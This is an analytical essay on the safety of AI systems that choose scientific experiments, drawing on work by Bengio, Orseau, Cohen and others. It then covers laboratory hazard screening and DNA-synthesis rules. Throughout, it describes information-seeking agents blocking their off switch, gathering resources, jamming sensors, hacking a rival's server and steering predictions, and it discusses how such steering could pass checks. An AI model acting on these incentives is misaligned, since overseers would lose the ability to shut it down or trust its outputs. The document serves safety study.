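An agent that counts only the information it will gain in the next five steps has no reason to touch the switch, so the concern applies to agents whose horizon extends past the moment when people would stop them. Theorists sometimes define information-seeking agents with a fixed lifetime, as *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) does.

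The agent also needs a fair chance of success before it tries to block the switch. If a failed attempt only wastes a step, an agent with a long horizon tries when its chance of success is above one in six. If people respond to a failed attempt by switching the agent off immediately, the chance has to be above one half. A weak agent under close watch would therefore leave the switch alone, but might try to block it as it became more capable.

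Resources can help an agent learn more even if nobody threatens it. Suppose each room holds one bit, and the agent can spend two steps fetching a tool that lets it visit two rooms per step instead of one. In five steps it then learns 6 bits instead of 5. If only five rooms were left, the tool would add nothing. How much an agent wants resources therefore depends on how many questions it has. An agent uncertain about one catalyst would soon have enough equipment, but one that considers every computable environment could find a use for almost anything.

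The argument about people is the least certain. People can obstruct an experiment, but they also supply instruments and samples, and they are complicated enough to be worth studying. An agent seeking information might have good reasons to keep people around, but none of those reasons would require it to respect their wishes.

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analyzed a related case in which an agent can rewrite its own inputs with a "delusion box". An agent that wants rewards uses the box to give itself the maximum once it is confident enough that the box exists. If its reward averages 0.5 without the box, it does this at a probability of 2/3. From then on it only has to protect itself, so it behaves like an agent whose sole aim is survival. Aslanides saw the first half of this behavior in his maze, where a reward-seeking agent went straight to a square that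 made all its later rewards maximal and then ignored everything else.

A knowledge-seeking agent would not use the delusion box because it already knows whatever it would feed itself and so would learn nothing, Orseau explains in a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013). He concedes that the entropy seeker's attraction to noise could count as a kind of self-delusion.

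Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent also tries to survive, but only to keep learning. If the only way to answer its last open question was an experiment that would destroy it just after it saw the result, it would presumably run that experiment. Ring and Orseau present most of their conclusions as arguments rather than theorems, and their agent is the older kind, which seeks surprise. Aslanides's experiments did not include an off switch.

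### The limit on total information

One reply is that an information seeker can expect to gain only a limited amount in total, because its expected gains add up to the expected fall in its uncertainty, and uncertainty can't fall below zero. For example, an agent that starts with 1,000 equally likely hypotheses can expect to learn at most 9.97 bits over its lifetime. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove a version of this limit for an agent that learns about its environment and about a human mentor.

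The limit is a theorem, but it assumes that the prior has finite entropy, and some priors over infinitely many hypotheses don't. The limit doesn't apply to the entropy seeker, which collects 4 bits from every frame of noise and so would have a lasting reason to protect the television that shows the noise.

Even where the limit holds, the agent still has a reason to block the switch. All the figures in the maze table are already within a limit of 10 bits. Suppose instead that the maze has five rooms worth 1 bit each and a sixth worth 0.001 bits. Leaving the switch alone gives 5 bits, and blocking it gives 5.001. The agent blocks the switch because nothing in its reward offsets the extra 0.001 bits.

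Such small gains are common, because repeating a noisy test reduces uncertainty but never removes it. In one of Aslanides's runs, the information seeker was still exploring at step 200, long after it had visited every square it could reach. The squares that dispensed rewards did so only some of the time, so a square that had given none might still have been one of them.

A penalty of 0.01 bits for touching the switch would make the agent leave it alone in the six-room maze. With ten full rooms, the penalty would have to exceed 5 bits, so whoever set it would need to know roughly how much the agent still expected to learn. They would also have to think of every other way the agent could avoid being switched off.

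### Is curiosity the same as seeking power?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that power-seeking can follow directly from curiosity, without being a means to some other reward. They extend this warning to an AI scientist that pursues truth "purely out of intellectual curiosity". Their argument is about empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the states that follow.

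Information seeking differs from empowerment. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) expresses information seeking as the information that future observations carry about unknown properties of the environment, given the agent's actions. An agent in a hall with eight doors, each leading to a room it knows perfectly, has 3 bits of empowerment but nothing to learn. If an agent can only look through a telescope it can't steer, it may learn a great deal even though it has no empowerment.

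The derivation is also weaker than the title suggests. It starts from Self-AIXI, a reward-seeking relative of AIXI that learns partly by predicting its own actions. As Self-AIXI learns, its behaviour approaches the best possible, and Hayashi and Takahashi interpret the remaining gap as one term in a formula for estimating empowerment. Closing the gap makes the estimate more accurate but doesn't move the agent towards situations where it has more control. They describe their results as primarily conceptual and report no experiments.

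Control can still help an information seeker learn, as the tool in the maze did. So the paper's warning may well be right for some curious agents, but the support for it comes from the informal argument about resources.

### Exploring a dangerous world

Thorough exploration is risky for the agent too. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study reward-seeking agents guaranteed to eventually do as well as possible in any computable environment. They prove that, with probability 1, such an agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, which they define as no longer having any real opportunity to destroy itself. The proof assumes that the true environment offers no way to get nearly maximal rewards forever.

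To keep its guarantee, the agent has to allow for the possibility that trying something one more time will lead to perfect rewards from then on. It therefore keeps trying everything that remains possible. If one course of action has a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the total risk reaches 63% after 100 attempts and 99% after 459. One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

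Several existing agents with such guarantees explore by seeking information. One of them, Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more (*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, 2019). Cohen and colleagues find that all of these agents end up destroyed or incapacitated.

The theorem doesn't directly cover an agent whose only reward is information. Orseau and colleagues show that their information seeker avoids inescapable traps, since a trap would end its learning. But an agent exploring an unfamiliar world often can't tell which actions are traps. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of being a trap, and the agent expects to learn 20 bits elsewhere. The risk reduces its expected learning by 0.2 bits, so it would take the action if it expected to learn 0.5 bits from it. When only 1 bit is left to learn elsewhere, the same risk reduces its expected learning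 by only 0.01 bits, so the agent accepts more danger as it has less left to learn.

A reward-seeking agent may stop exploring when it expects less reward from exploring than from a safe option. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one option always gives a reward of 0.5. Another may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or may never give any. After the second option fails at step 100, the probability that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103. Another try has a value of at most 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe option, so the agent stops trying. An information-seeking agent would continue, because it would learn nothing from the safe option but can expect to gain about 0.0014 bits from one more try.

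The paper's remedy is an agent called Mentee, which lets a mentor, possibly a human, explore for it. Mentee hands over control more often when it expects to learn more that way. Cohen and colleagues prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. In a simple simulated world with a weak mentor, it did better than both the mentor and the agents that explored everything. How well this approach protects against dangerous exploration depends on how well the mentor judges what is dangerous.

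### An agent with no reason to reach outside

The 2021 paper that proved the limit on total information also describes BoMAI, an agent designed to be "unambitious", meaning it would gain nothing by changing the outside world. BoMAI sits in a sealed room with a human operator and seeks only the reward for the current episode. Opening the door ends the episode, so by the time anything it does can affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it cares about. It may hand a whole episode to a human mentor when it expects to learn enough from doing so, and it doesn't explore on its own.

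Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor. They also show that over time it learns that outside events don't affect its reward, but this second result needs an extra assumption, which they examined in experiments. The amount of help it needs is limited but could be enormous. Their bound on the total of the squared exploration probabilities is:

exploration constant × entropy of the prior / (prior of the true environment × prior of the mentor's true policy)

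With a constant of 1, an entropy of 10 and priors of 0.01 for each truth, the bound is 100,000, which would allow 100,000 episodes under the mentor's full control. The paper also describes the design as "not remotely tractable", so nobody could run it as written.

Even in the sealed room, BoMAI has some reason to keep the operator from leaving early, because it would get zero reward for the rest of the episode. A knowledge-seeking agent could work under the same rules if its reward counted only what it learned before the door opened. It would then be like the agent in the maze that counts five steps and leaves the switch alone. But the 2021 proofs are about an agent that seeks rewards and leaves exploration to a human, so a version that seeks information would need its own proofs.

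## Whether choosing experiments gives a predictor a goal

An agent that seeks only information can have a reason to block its own off switch, as the maze with ten rooms showed. A laboratory's selector may use the same score, since it also picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain. If using that score makes a system an agent, connecting a selector to a predictor would bring back the danger that Bengio and colleagues designed the predictor to avoid. The argument for this has three premises:

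1. Choosing an experiment means choosing an action by its predicted effects.
2. A system that chooses actions by their predicted effects, in order to raise some quantity, is goal-directed.
3. Capable goal-directed systems acquire instrumental goals, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and removing obstacles.

If all three are true, a capable system for choosing experiments will acquire instrumental goals.

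### Who does the choosing

The usual reply to the first premise is that the predictor chooses nothing. It gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the microscope, and the selector picks the test. Critics answer that this distinction may be only verbal. If somebody always makes the move that a chess program rates highest, the program becomes a chess player, although nothing inside it has changed. In the same way, once the selector's rule is fixed, the predictor's numbers determine which experiment the laboratory runs.

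With the impurity at a probability of 0.75, the microscope scored 0.41 bits and the cooler run 0.14. If the predictor gave 0.7 and 0.3 for the microscope instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the microscope's score would drop to 0.09 and the selector would choose the cooler run. Those two false probabilities would be enough to stop the laboratory from collecting the microscope images that could show they were false.

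Separating the predictor from the selector therefore helps only if the predictor's probabilities don't depend on how the selector will use them. A laboratory can roughly check this by asking for the same probabilities several times, telling the predictor in turn that the selector will pick the most informative test, the least informative one, or one at random. An honest predictor should give 0.9 and 0.1 every time, because the selector's rule has no effect on the particles in the pellet. Passing this check is weak evidence of independence, since a predictor capable of steering the laboratory might also recognise the check.

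### Whether a preference for information is a goal

Bengio and colleagues define goal-directedness as a preference for one state of the world over another. A selector that uses expected information gain has no preference between the possible results of a test. The test would still score 0.41 bits if the laboratory swapped the labels "enlarged" and "not enlarged" in the microscope's records. The selector gains nothing from a result that implicates the impurity or rules it out, whereas the company that sold the feedstock might.

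But the selector does rank futures where the laboratory knows more above ones where it knows less, and what a laboratory knows is also a state of the world. By the 2025 definition, the selector is goal-directed to some degree, and so is a spreadsheet that sorts tests by bits per dollar. So the second premise is true, but it applies to so many harmless programs that the objection depends mostly on the third.

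The 2025 paper adds that pursuing a goal requires a lasting memory of what the goal is. Scientist AI is supposed to have no such memory and to handle each question afresh, so identical questions get the same answer. A laboratory that uses it still has a memory in its log of results, queue of orders and selector settings.

### What would make instrumental goals pay

A reason to stay switched on affects what a system does only if some available action would help it stay on and the benefit counts toward its score. The designers of a laboratory can limit both the available actions and the benefits that count.

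#### The horizon

Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to keep an AI from forming complex and dangerous plans. Suppose a reactor has ten free slots and each run gives 0.1 bits. The selector could use one slot to install a second reactor, doubling the number of runs in every later slot. A selector that looks one step ahead scores the installation at 0 because it gives no information, and collects 1 bit over the ten slots. A selector that adds up all ten slots expects 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits from installing the reactor, so it does. The laboratory's manager might welcome this, but the same calculation also favours getting the budget extended or delaying a maintenance shutdown.

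A one-step horizon removes this incentive, but the selector then misses combinations such as the two hidden switches. The limit also has to cover time and money, because if a single "experiment" can be a six-month programme with its own purchases and contractors, the selector can choose a long plan in one step. Engineers can also lengthen the horizon by accident. If they adjust a one-step selector every quarter and keep whichever settings led to the most discoveries, they are tuning it for results over a quarter.

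#### The menu

If the selector can only choose from 40 runs on a small test reactor, and none of them affects the budget, the network or the selector's own computer, it has no way to protect itself, however far ahead it plans. A much larger set of runs can be safe in the same way. Ten dials with ten settings each allow 10 billion runs, too many for anyone to read through, but an engineer can check what the dials control.

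This check fails if a program writes its experiments as free text and a robot or a contractor carries them out, because a protocol could then include an instruction that nobody thought to forbid. Bengio and colleagues accept some agency in narrow systems on similar grounds. They say an agent might operate safely if its abilities are limited enough, and give a drug-discovery robot as an example of a restricted set of actions.

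#### Sampling or maximising

The experiment generator in the 2025 plan samples experiments instead of always picking the one with the highest score. This weakens the push towards any one plan and gives people time to notice a bad one, but a bad plan can still be picked. Suppose there are 999 ordinary experiments worth 0.1 bits each and one dangerous plan that the system scores at 5 bits. A program that maximises the score picks the dangerous plan immediately. One that samples in proportion to the score picks it 4.8% of the time, but over 20 draws the chance of picking it at least once is 62%. If the scores were raised to the fourth power before sampling, the chance on a single draw would be 99.98%.

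The paper itself warns that asking the AI for action plans could bring back instrumental goals even without a reward, because sampling the most probable plans might resemble maximising a reward.

#### A person or an ordering program

A person who picks from a ranked list can use facts that the score leaves out, such as how many pellets remain and how old they are. If the person always takes the first item, this works like the ordering program with a delay. Leaving experiments off the list also influences the choice, since a chemist who sees five suggestions will probably not run the one ranked sixth. The person's choice is a safeguard only if they can add experiments of their own and sometimes do.

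These limits weaken the third premise because they remove the actions and rewards that would make instrumental goals useful. A capable system could still be harmful if someone later gives it more options or a longer time horizon.

### Tampering with the sources of information

A selector could also raise its score by interfering with whatever supplies the information. This can happen even with a one-step horizon.

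Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, and a test points to the right one 90% of the time. Somebody jams the sensor so that it always points to the first hypothesis, but the software still treats the readings as genuine. After five readings, the software gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.99998, whichever one is true. The recorded uncertainty has fallen by nearly 1 bit. Five genuine readings would reduce it by 0.96 bits on average, because they sometimes disagree. A system rewarded for the recorded fall in uncertainty would therefore do slightly better by jamming the sensor.

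A selector that scores the plan beforehand, using a model that includes the jamming, would give it 0 bits. Scoring plans this way protects against false information but not against theft. If a rival company already knows why the same catalyst fails, breaking into its server could remove all 0.81 bits of the chemist's remaining uncertainty, about twice what the microscope is expected to remove. That estimate would be correct, and a selector given that option would choose it.

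Bengio and colleagues propose two protections. The first excludes hacking from the scope of an experiment. The second treats the AI's own computations as outside the world that the experiment describes. In that imagined world, changing the AI's code has no effect on anything the experiment measures, so a plan to change it has no benefit.

The exclusion is easy to apply to a menu of 40 runs but hard to apply to free text, because someone has to define hacking in advance. Treating the computations as external also makes the system ignore an experiment's effects on its own computer. If an experiment would overload the circuit that powers that computer, the imagined world does not include the connection, so the system has no reason to seek or avoid the overload.

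The imagined world may also contradict the data. The predictor might have maintenance records showing that the reactor and the computer share a circuit. If the question describes something to which the model assigns zero probability, the probability of the answer becomes 0 divided by 0, and any number satisfies the training objective. The authors raise this problem for imagined worlds in general, because it would leave a hidden agent free to choose the number. They suggest using a second copy of the AI to judge whether releasing the first one's answer could cause harm.

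### Training that ignores consequences

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues address the problem with consequence-invariant training, which keeps the real-world effects of a model's answers from influencing its updates. They also exclude effects that people only predict or hope for, and they apply the requirement to the training objective, the rule for updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep.

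The Predictor may still predict consequences. If it gives a run a 10% chance of success and the laboratory cancels the run, the training can't credit the Predictor for the money saved. The Predictor can also estimate what would happen if it released that 10% estimate. The paper treats a released answer as a variable set from outside, whereas the 2025 proposal leaves out the AI's computations.

Accuracy alone would not stop a Predictor from steering outcomes, as an example in the paper shows. A marker moves one step left or right each turn. It moves right with whatever probability between 0.25 and 0.75 the Predictor announces, so every announcement in that range is correct. A Predictor that announced 0.75 whenever the marker was below +5 and 0.25 whenever it was above would be perfectly accurate, but it would also bring the marker from 0 to +5 in ten turns on average and hold it near there.

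The formal version of the requirement rules out this kind of steering by swapping futures that were equally likely beforehand, which in the example means swapping left and right. The Predictor's announcements have to mirror each other, so any pull towards +5 on the right comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the left. No Predictor that meets this condition can steer the marker to +5 from everywhere. A Predictor that steers it to 0 would still pass, because 0 is its own mirror image, and the paper acknowledges this gap. The ideal Bayesian posterior always meets the condition. A real network in training will make uneven errors and almost certainly won't, so the paper requires only that the training process treat the swapped futures alike.

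#### The safety bound

The paper's main theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose use would raise the risk of a specified harm above a limit even with a guardrail in place. The probability is at most the product of two numbers:

- the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those that fit the target about equally well
- the largest factor by which training increases that share

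If the share is one in a billion and training raises it at most 1,000 times, the probability is at most one in a million. The theorem is simple algebra, but in practice nobody can compute the two numbers directly. Testers could show that a claimed share is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors, but finding none would not prove the claim right.

The authors expect the share to be tiny because the harms they consider need many coordinated errors. In their example, a chatbot guardrail would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a probability of 0.01 and all were independent, the chance would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰, a figure they offer only to give a sense of scale. This reasoning is much weaker for a biased choice of experiment, because two wrong numbers were enough to steer a laboratory away from the microscope. Such a choice does far less harm than the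 errors the theorem is about, but it could happen many times in a long project.

### When chosen data return to training

The 2026 argument assumes that the dataset stays fixed during training, that the Predictor's released answers don't feed back into training, and that nobody has curated the observations adversarially. A laboratory loop makes all three assumptions harder to satisfy. Suppose a predictor trains on 100 records, its probabilities lead the selector to choose the cooler run, and the result becomes record 101. The laboratory then trains a new predictor on all 101 records, one of which exists because of the first predictor's answers.

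Each training run in the loop can still meet the requirements when considered separately. Bengio and colleagues allow new observations to enter a larger dataset as ordinary records for a later run. A convenient record 101 cannot affect the first predictor's training, which ended at record 100. If the one-in-a-million bound held for every run, the chance of producing a dangerous predictor in 1,000 runs would be at most 0.1%.

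The argument weakens if anything besides the records carries over between rounds. A laboratory could, for example, save computing by starting each new predictor from the old one's weights. But the theorem compares trained predictors with randomly initialised ones, and a network that has been through 50 rounds is not randomly initialised.

Choosing between versions is a bigger problem. Suppose a laboratory tries eight versions of its predictor each quarter, keeps the one whose experiments led to the most discoveries, and makes the next eight from it. This selects predictors by their consequences, which the requirement forbids. After seven quarters, the surviving predictor is one of 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, that the process could have produced. Multiplying one in a million by 2.1 million gives more than 1, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the danger is small, although it may be. The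 paper's rule is to choose between versions only by measures computed from the fixed dataset.

A problem with one predictor can also pass to the next through the records. If the first predictor gave false probabilities for the microscope, the second trains on a dataset with no microscope images. This is the same statistical bias as in the straight-line example, but here the missing data would also hide any steering by the first predictor. The paper considers it hard to curate data so that an honest posterior causes a particular harm, and very unlikely to happen by accident, and it leaves such attacks outside its analysis. In a laboratory loop, however, the previous predictor does part of the curating. The case for trusting each predictor therefore depends partly on the one before it, back to the records that people collected themselves.

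People can break this dependence by choosing some experiments without looking at the predictor's numbers. They can also record who or what chose each experiment. The 2026 framework can already include this record, because it represents the choice of observation separately from its result.

Another option is to leave the predictor's weights unchanged and include new results in the next question. An ideal Bayesian predictor would give the same answers either way. But including the results comes close to the 2025 recipe for turning Scientist AI into an agent, since the question supplies the memory that the AI lacks. Including the experimental results but not the predictor's earlier answers would reduce this risk, though the results still reveal something about what has happened.

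### Whether good science needs an agent

Some critics think these precautions would make the system a poor scientist. They argue that active search is the best way to learn, and that a laboratory that forbids its AI to do it will fall behind one that doesn't. Some add that a system without agency might need more computing to reach the same ability, which could cancel part of the safety benefit. Critics also argue that nobody can learn causes from records alone.

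The last point is right about records that contain only observations, as the plant's logbook showed, but it doesn't follow that the predictor has to act. If the chemist tosses a coin to set the reactor's temperature, the results give the same evidence about the cause as if a program had chosen the test. The predictor needs data from interventions, which people or a separate selector can supply.

Bengio and colleagues give a similar reply to the claim that competitive AI must run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt. They say that people or the Scaffold, the auditable code around the Predictor, can do the searching. They allow tools on three conditions: the tool must reduce the error in answering the current question, its output may enter only as information attached to the question, and its use must not train the Predictor to steer the world. A simulation or a proof checker easily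 meets these conditions, but a new experiment fits them less well because it adds evidence instead of improving a calculation from existing evidence.

The criticism about speed is harder to answer. The paper reports no experiment comparing this design with an agent that learns from its own successes. The trained design policies for locating hidden sources suggest a middle way, since they learned to search entirely in simulation, without feedback from real outcomes. But they are still long-horizon selectors trained to maximise a reward, and the 2025 paper warns that such training in a simulator could also produce dangerous behaviour. The concern seems small for a policy that only decides where to measure next, and much larger for a general system trained on simulated research careers.

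Even if the reply succeeds, the guarantees cover only the Predictor, and a loop in which software chooses and orders experiments is probably an agentic system. Using such a loop to speed up science, one of the main uses proposed in 2025, therefore falls at least partly outside the 2026 safety argument.

### A checklist for a laboratory

The risk depends on the answers to these questions together. Planning many steps ahead does little harm when the predictor can only choose from 40 reactor runs, but a predictor that can write its own experiments in free text can be dangerous even when it plans only one step ahead.

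| Question | Reassuring answer | Worrying answer |
|---|---|---|
| Do the predictor's numbers change when the selector's rule changes? | No, in repeated checks | Yes, or nobody has checked |
| Can an inspector read the rule that picks the experiment? | Yes, it takes a few lines | No, a neural network does everything |
| What counts towards an experiment's score? | What this run should teach | Everything the project will achieve |
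| How long and how costly can one step be? | A day and $500 | There is no limit |
| What can an experiment affect? | The reactor and its valves | The budget, the network or the selector's computer |
| Who can write to the record of results? | Only the instruments, with a log that people check | The system that the results reward |
| Can a person add or refuse experiments? | Yes, and the log shows that people do both | In principle, but people always take the top item |
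| How do results reach the predictor? | In a frozen dataset for a new training run | Through continuous updates while it is in use |
| How does the laboratory choose between versions? | By accuracy on a fixed set of records | By the discoveries each version led to |
| Who chooses the experiments that enter the training data? | People choose a set share without seeing the predictor's numbers | The selector chooses all of them |

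## Screening proposed experiments for hazards

A program that chooses experiments only by their expected information gain can injure someone without any goal of doing so, because that measure has no term for harms such as a burn, a leak or a sick animal. In *Constrained Bayesian Experimental Design via Online Planning*, the program maximises the total gain over a set of admissible experiments, so any safety limit has to be part of how that set is defined.

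Laboratories screen proposals for hazards separately from scoring them, and a proposal that fails the screen doesn't run, however much it would teach. If a laboratory instead subtracted harm from the score, valuing a bit of information at $1,000 and an injury at $100,000, a run worth 3 bits would justify up to a 3% chance of injuring someone. Few laboratories would accept that risk, which is why they keep the screen separate.

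A screen has to catch several kinds of harm:

- **Dangerous products or reactions.** Two harmless liquids may give off a toxic gas when mixed.
- **Damage to equipment.** A run may overheat the reactor or clog a pump.
- **Release outside the laboratory.** Gas may escape through a vent, or live cells through a drain.
- **Harm to people or animals under study.** The dose that would teach most about a drug may also make the animals ill.
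- **Lasting side effects.** A run may contaminate an instrument that other groups use, or use up the last old pellet.

No single check covers all of these. A temperature limit protects the reactor but does nothing for the pellet, so laboratories use several layers.

### Limits and fixed rules

The first layer of screening is a list of allowed materials and conditions. If the laboratory stocks 60 chemicals and caps the quantity, temperature and pressure, the selector can't propose anything outside those limits. But limits on single materials don't rule out dangerous combinations. Bleach and acid, for example, are ordinary supplies that release chlorine gas when mixed. Sixty chemicals make 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three, and a chemist can review all the pairs but probably not all the groups of three.

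According to the law firm Jones Day (2026), a White House policy issued in July 2026 restricts federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which broadly means work that could make a pathogen more harmful.

In the second layer, a program checks each proposal against written rules. Suppose a reaction releases 50 kilojoules per mole and the proposal feeds in 0.02 moles per second, which produces 1 kilowatt of heat. If the cooling system can remove 1.5 kilowatts, the proposal passes. If the selector doubles the feed rate, the heat rises to 2 kilowatts and the program rejects the proposal.

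Fixed screening rules give the same answer every time, and an inspector can read them. They fail when nobody wrote the relevant rule or when an input is wrong. For example, if the program's table lists 50 kilojoules of heat for a reaction but a side reaction releases more, the program may approve a dangerous run. A relief valve that opens at a set pressure doesn't depend on the table, so it still works when the software is wrong.

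### Orders for synthetic DNA

Some experiments need materials from an outside supplier, who can screen orders independently of the laboratory's own software. This screening is most developed for synthetic DNA. A customer sends a company a sequence as text, and before building the molecule, the company can compare the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who is ordering.

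In the United States, this began as voluntary guidance in 2010. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how the government revised the guidance in 2023 and then made screening a condition of research funding, until an executive order in 2025 left its future uncertain. The replacement came on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes the main requirements:

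- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers (machines that make DNA inside the laboratory) from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
- Suppliers must also verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
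- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

The rule about synthesisers is especially useful in an automated laboratory because it applies equally to jobs from a student and jobs from a selector. A researcher who commits a violation can lose their funding and up to five years of eligibility, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

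The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), and NTI says it will be fully in force in October 2027. The policy depends heavily on NIST, which must write the standards and test the screeners. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time and its funding is uncertain.

The policy covers only federally funded work. A Senate bill would require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework*, 2026). In GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), scientists, security experts and former White House officials also call for mandatory screening. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and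 suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep access to the American market.

Like every other layer, DNA screening has gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad et al., 2026) sets a 2030 goal of having 90% of providers correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests.

### A predictor as a guardrail

Fixed rules and lists mostly catch hazards that somebody anticipated. The guardrail in the Scientist AI plan would also judge proposals that nobody has seen before. Bengio and colleagues describe three steps:

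1. The theory generator produces the plausible readings of a safety rule.
2. The inference machine estimates the probability that the proposal violates at least one of them.
3. If that probability is above a threshold, the guardrail rejects the proposal.

Suppose the chemist wants to heat a used pellet in air to see whether carbon burns off. If sulphur has poisoned the catalyst, heating it will also produce some sulphur dioxide, a toxic gas. The laboratory's rule is "no toxic emissions", which could mean three things.

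| Reading of the rule | Probability that the laboratory meant it | Probability that the test violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may breathe a harmful dose | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| No toxic gas may leave the reactor | 0.3 | 0.01 |
| The test may not produce any toxic gas | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Any test that violates one reading also violates those below it, so the probability of violating at least one is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail rejects the test. Averaging over the readings instead would give 0.0006 + 0.003 + 0.06 = 0.064, and the test would pass. The procedure is deliberately cautious, but how cautious depends on which readings count as plausible. If the builder ignored readings with a probability below 0.2, the estimate would fall to 0.01 and the test would pass.

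After a rejection, the paper suggests a safer fallback, either using a simpler AI that stays within narrower bounds or deferring to a person. Here the head of the laboratory could explain that a little gas is acceptable as long as the exhaust filter is working, and the chemist could resubmit the test.

#### Setting the threshold

If a run is worth $500 and an accident would cost $200,000, the run breaks even at an accident probability of 0.25%. A laboratory can't easily check estimates that small against its own record, because it would need about 1,200 similar runs without an accident to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.25%. For severe or irreversible harm, the acceptable probability would have to be far lower, and the record would be even less useful for checking it.

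The guardrail in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues compares the log-odds of harm with and without an action, and withholds the answer if the action raises them too much. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose an old valve has a 20% chance of leaking this week anyway, and a proposed run would raise that to 30%. The log-odds rise by 0.54, using natural logarithms. A second run would raise the chance of a fire from one in a million to one in 10,000, which raises the log-odds by 4.6. A threshold of 2 would block the second run and allow the first, although the first adds about 1,000 times as much probability of harm.

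That may be the right choice if a fire would be far worse than a leak, but it would be the wrong one if the two were equally bad. A laboratory would therefore need a threshold for each kind of harm, and probably a separate limit on the total risk.

#### Questions with an improbable premise

The guardrail also has to handle questions about situations that almost never happen. Suppose an engineer asks how likely a fire is if the cooling and both backup systems fail together, and the model gives that failure a probability of one in a million. The answer is the probability that the failure and a fire both happen, divided by the probability of the failure. If the true answer is 0.5, an error of one in a million in the probability of both happening could change the answer to 0 or 1.

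The 2025 paper proposes rejecting such questions, especially when harm could result, because a capable AI might exploit the unstable answer. This is inconvenient for safety work, since many accidents begin with an improbable failure. An engineer should answer those questions instead, in line with the paper's advice to defer to humans in high-risk cases.

The proposal also requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, but this does not make the two independent. If a laboratory uses one copy of a predictor to score experiments and another to screen them, a hazard missing from the training data will be missing from both.

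### How well language models recognise laboratory hazards

The full Scientist AI doesn't exist yet, so Bengio and colleagues plan to start by adapting existing language models, which can give a short explanation with each risk estimate. Several benchmarks test how well such models recognise hazards.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Safety Risks in Scientific Labs* introduces LabSafety Bench, which has 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended tasks. In these tasks, a model must identify hazards, assess risks or predict consequences. The study concludes that current models are far from reliable enough for safe laboratory work, and that their apparent understanding may lead researchers to trust unsafe advice. The trade magazine Lab Manager reports that the researchers tested 19 models and consistently found gaps in the tasks most like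 real experiments.

*LabShield* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, including three built to control robots. Performance dropped by an average of 32.0% from general multiple-choice questions to semi-open questions about professional laboratory scenarios. The drop was especially large for interpreting hazards and planning safely.

A multiple-choice question includes the hazard among its answers, whereas a guardrail has to identify it without prompting. Guessing also raises multiple-choice scores. With four options per question, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 70% on average. The open-ended results are therefore the better guide to how a guardrail would perform, but they don't include the two figures a laboratory needs, which are the share of hazardous proposals the model catches and the share of safe ones it wrongly flags. The models in LabShield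 also date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A guardrail also has to recognise malicious requests, which is a different skill from spotting accidental hazards. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with hazardous requests that require scientific knowledge in six fields. A model could refuse all of them and still approve a well-meant experiment that releases a dangerous amount of sulphur dioxide.

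### The most informative runs are the hardest to screen

Experiments are most informative where the model's predictions are uncertain, which is usually also where its estimates of harm are least reliable. Suppose a selector is choosing reactor runs to measure how much each one heats the reactor. The reactor becomes unsafe if its temperature rises by more than 60 degrees during a run, and the thermometer has an error of 2 degrees.

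| Run | Predicted rise | Information gain | Estimated chance of exceeding 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to earlier runs | 20 ± 2 | 0.50 bits | almost 0 |
| Far from earlier runs | 40 ± 20 | 3.33 bits | 16% |
| The same distant run, overconfident model | 40 ± 5 | 1.43 bits | 0.003% |

When the model's uncertainty is well calibrated, the ±20 that makes the distant run informative also raises its estimated danger, and the guardrail blocks it. A guardrail that works properly will therefore reject many of the experiments the selector ranks highest. An overconfident model is worse because it still ranks the distant run first but estimates the danger at 3 in 100,000, so the guardrail lets the run through. The straight-line model fitted only to measurements at the ends of its range was overconfident in this way.

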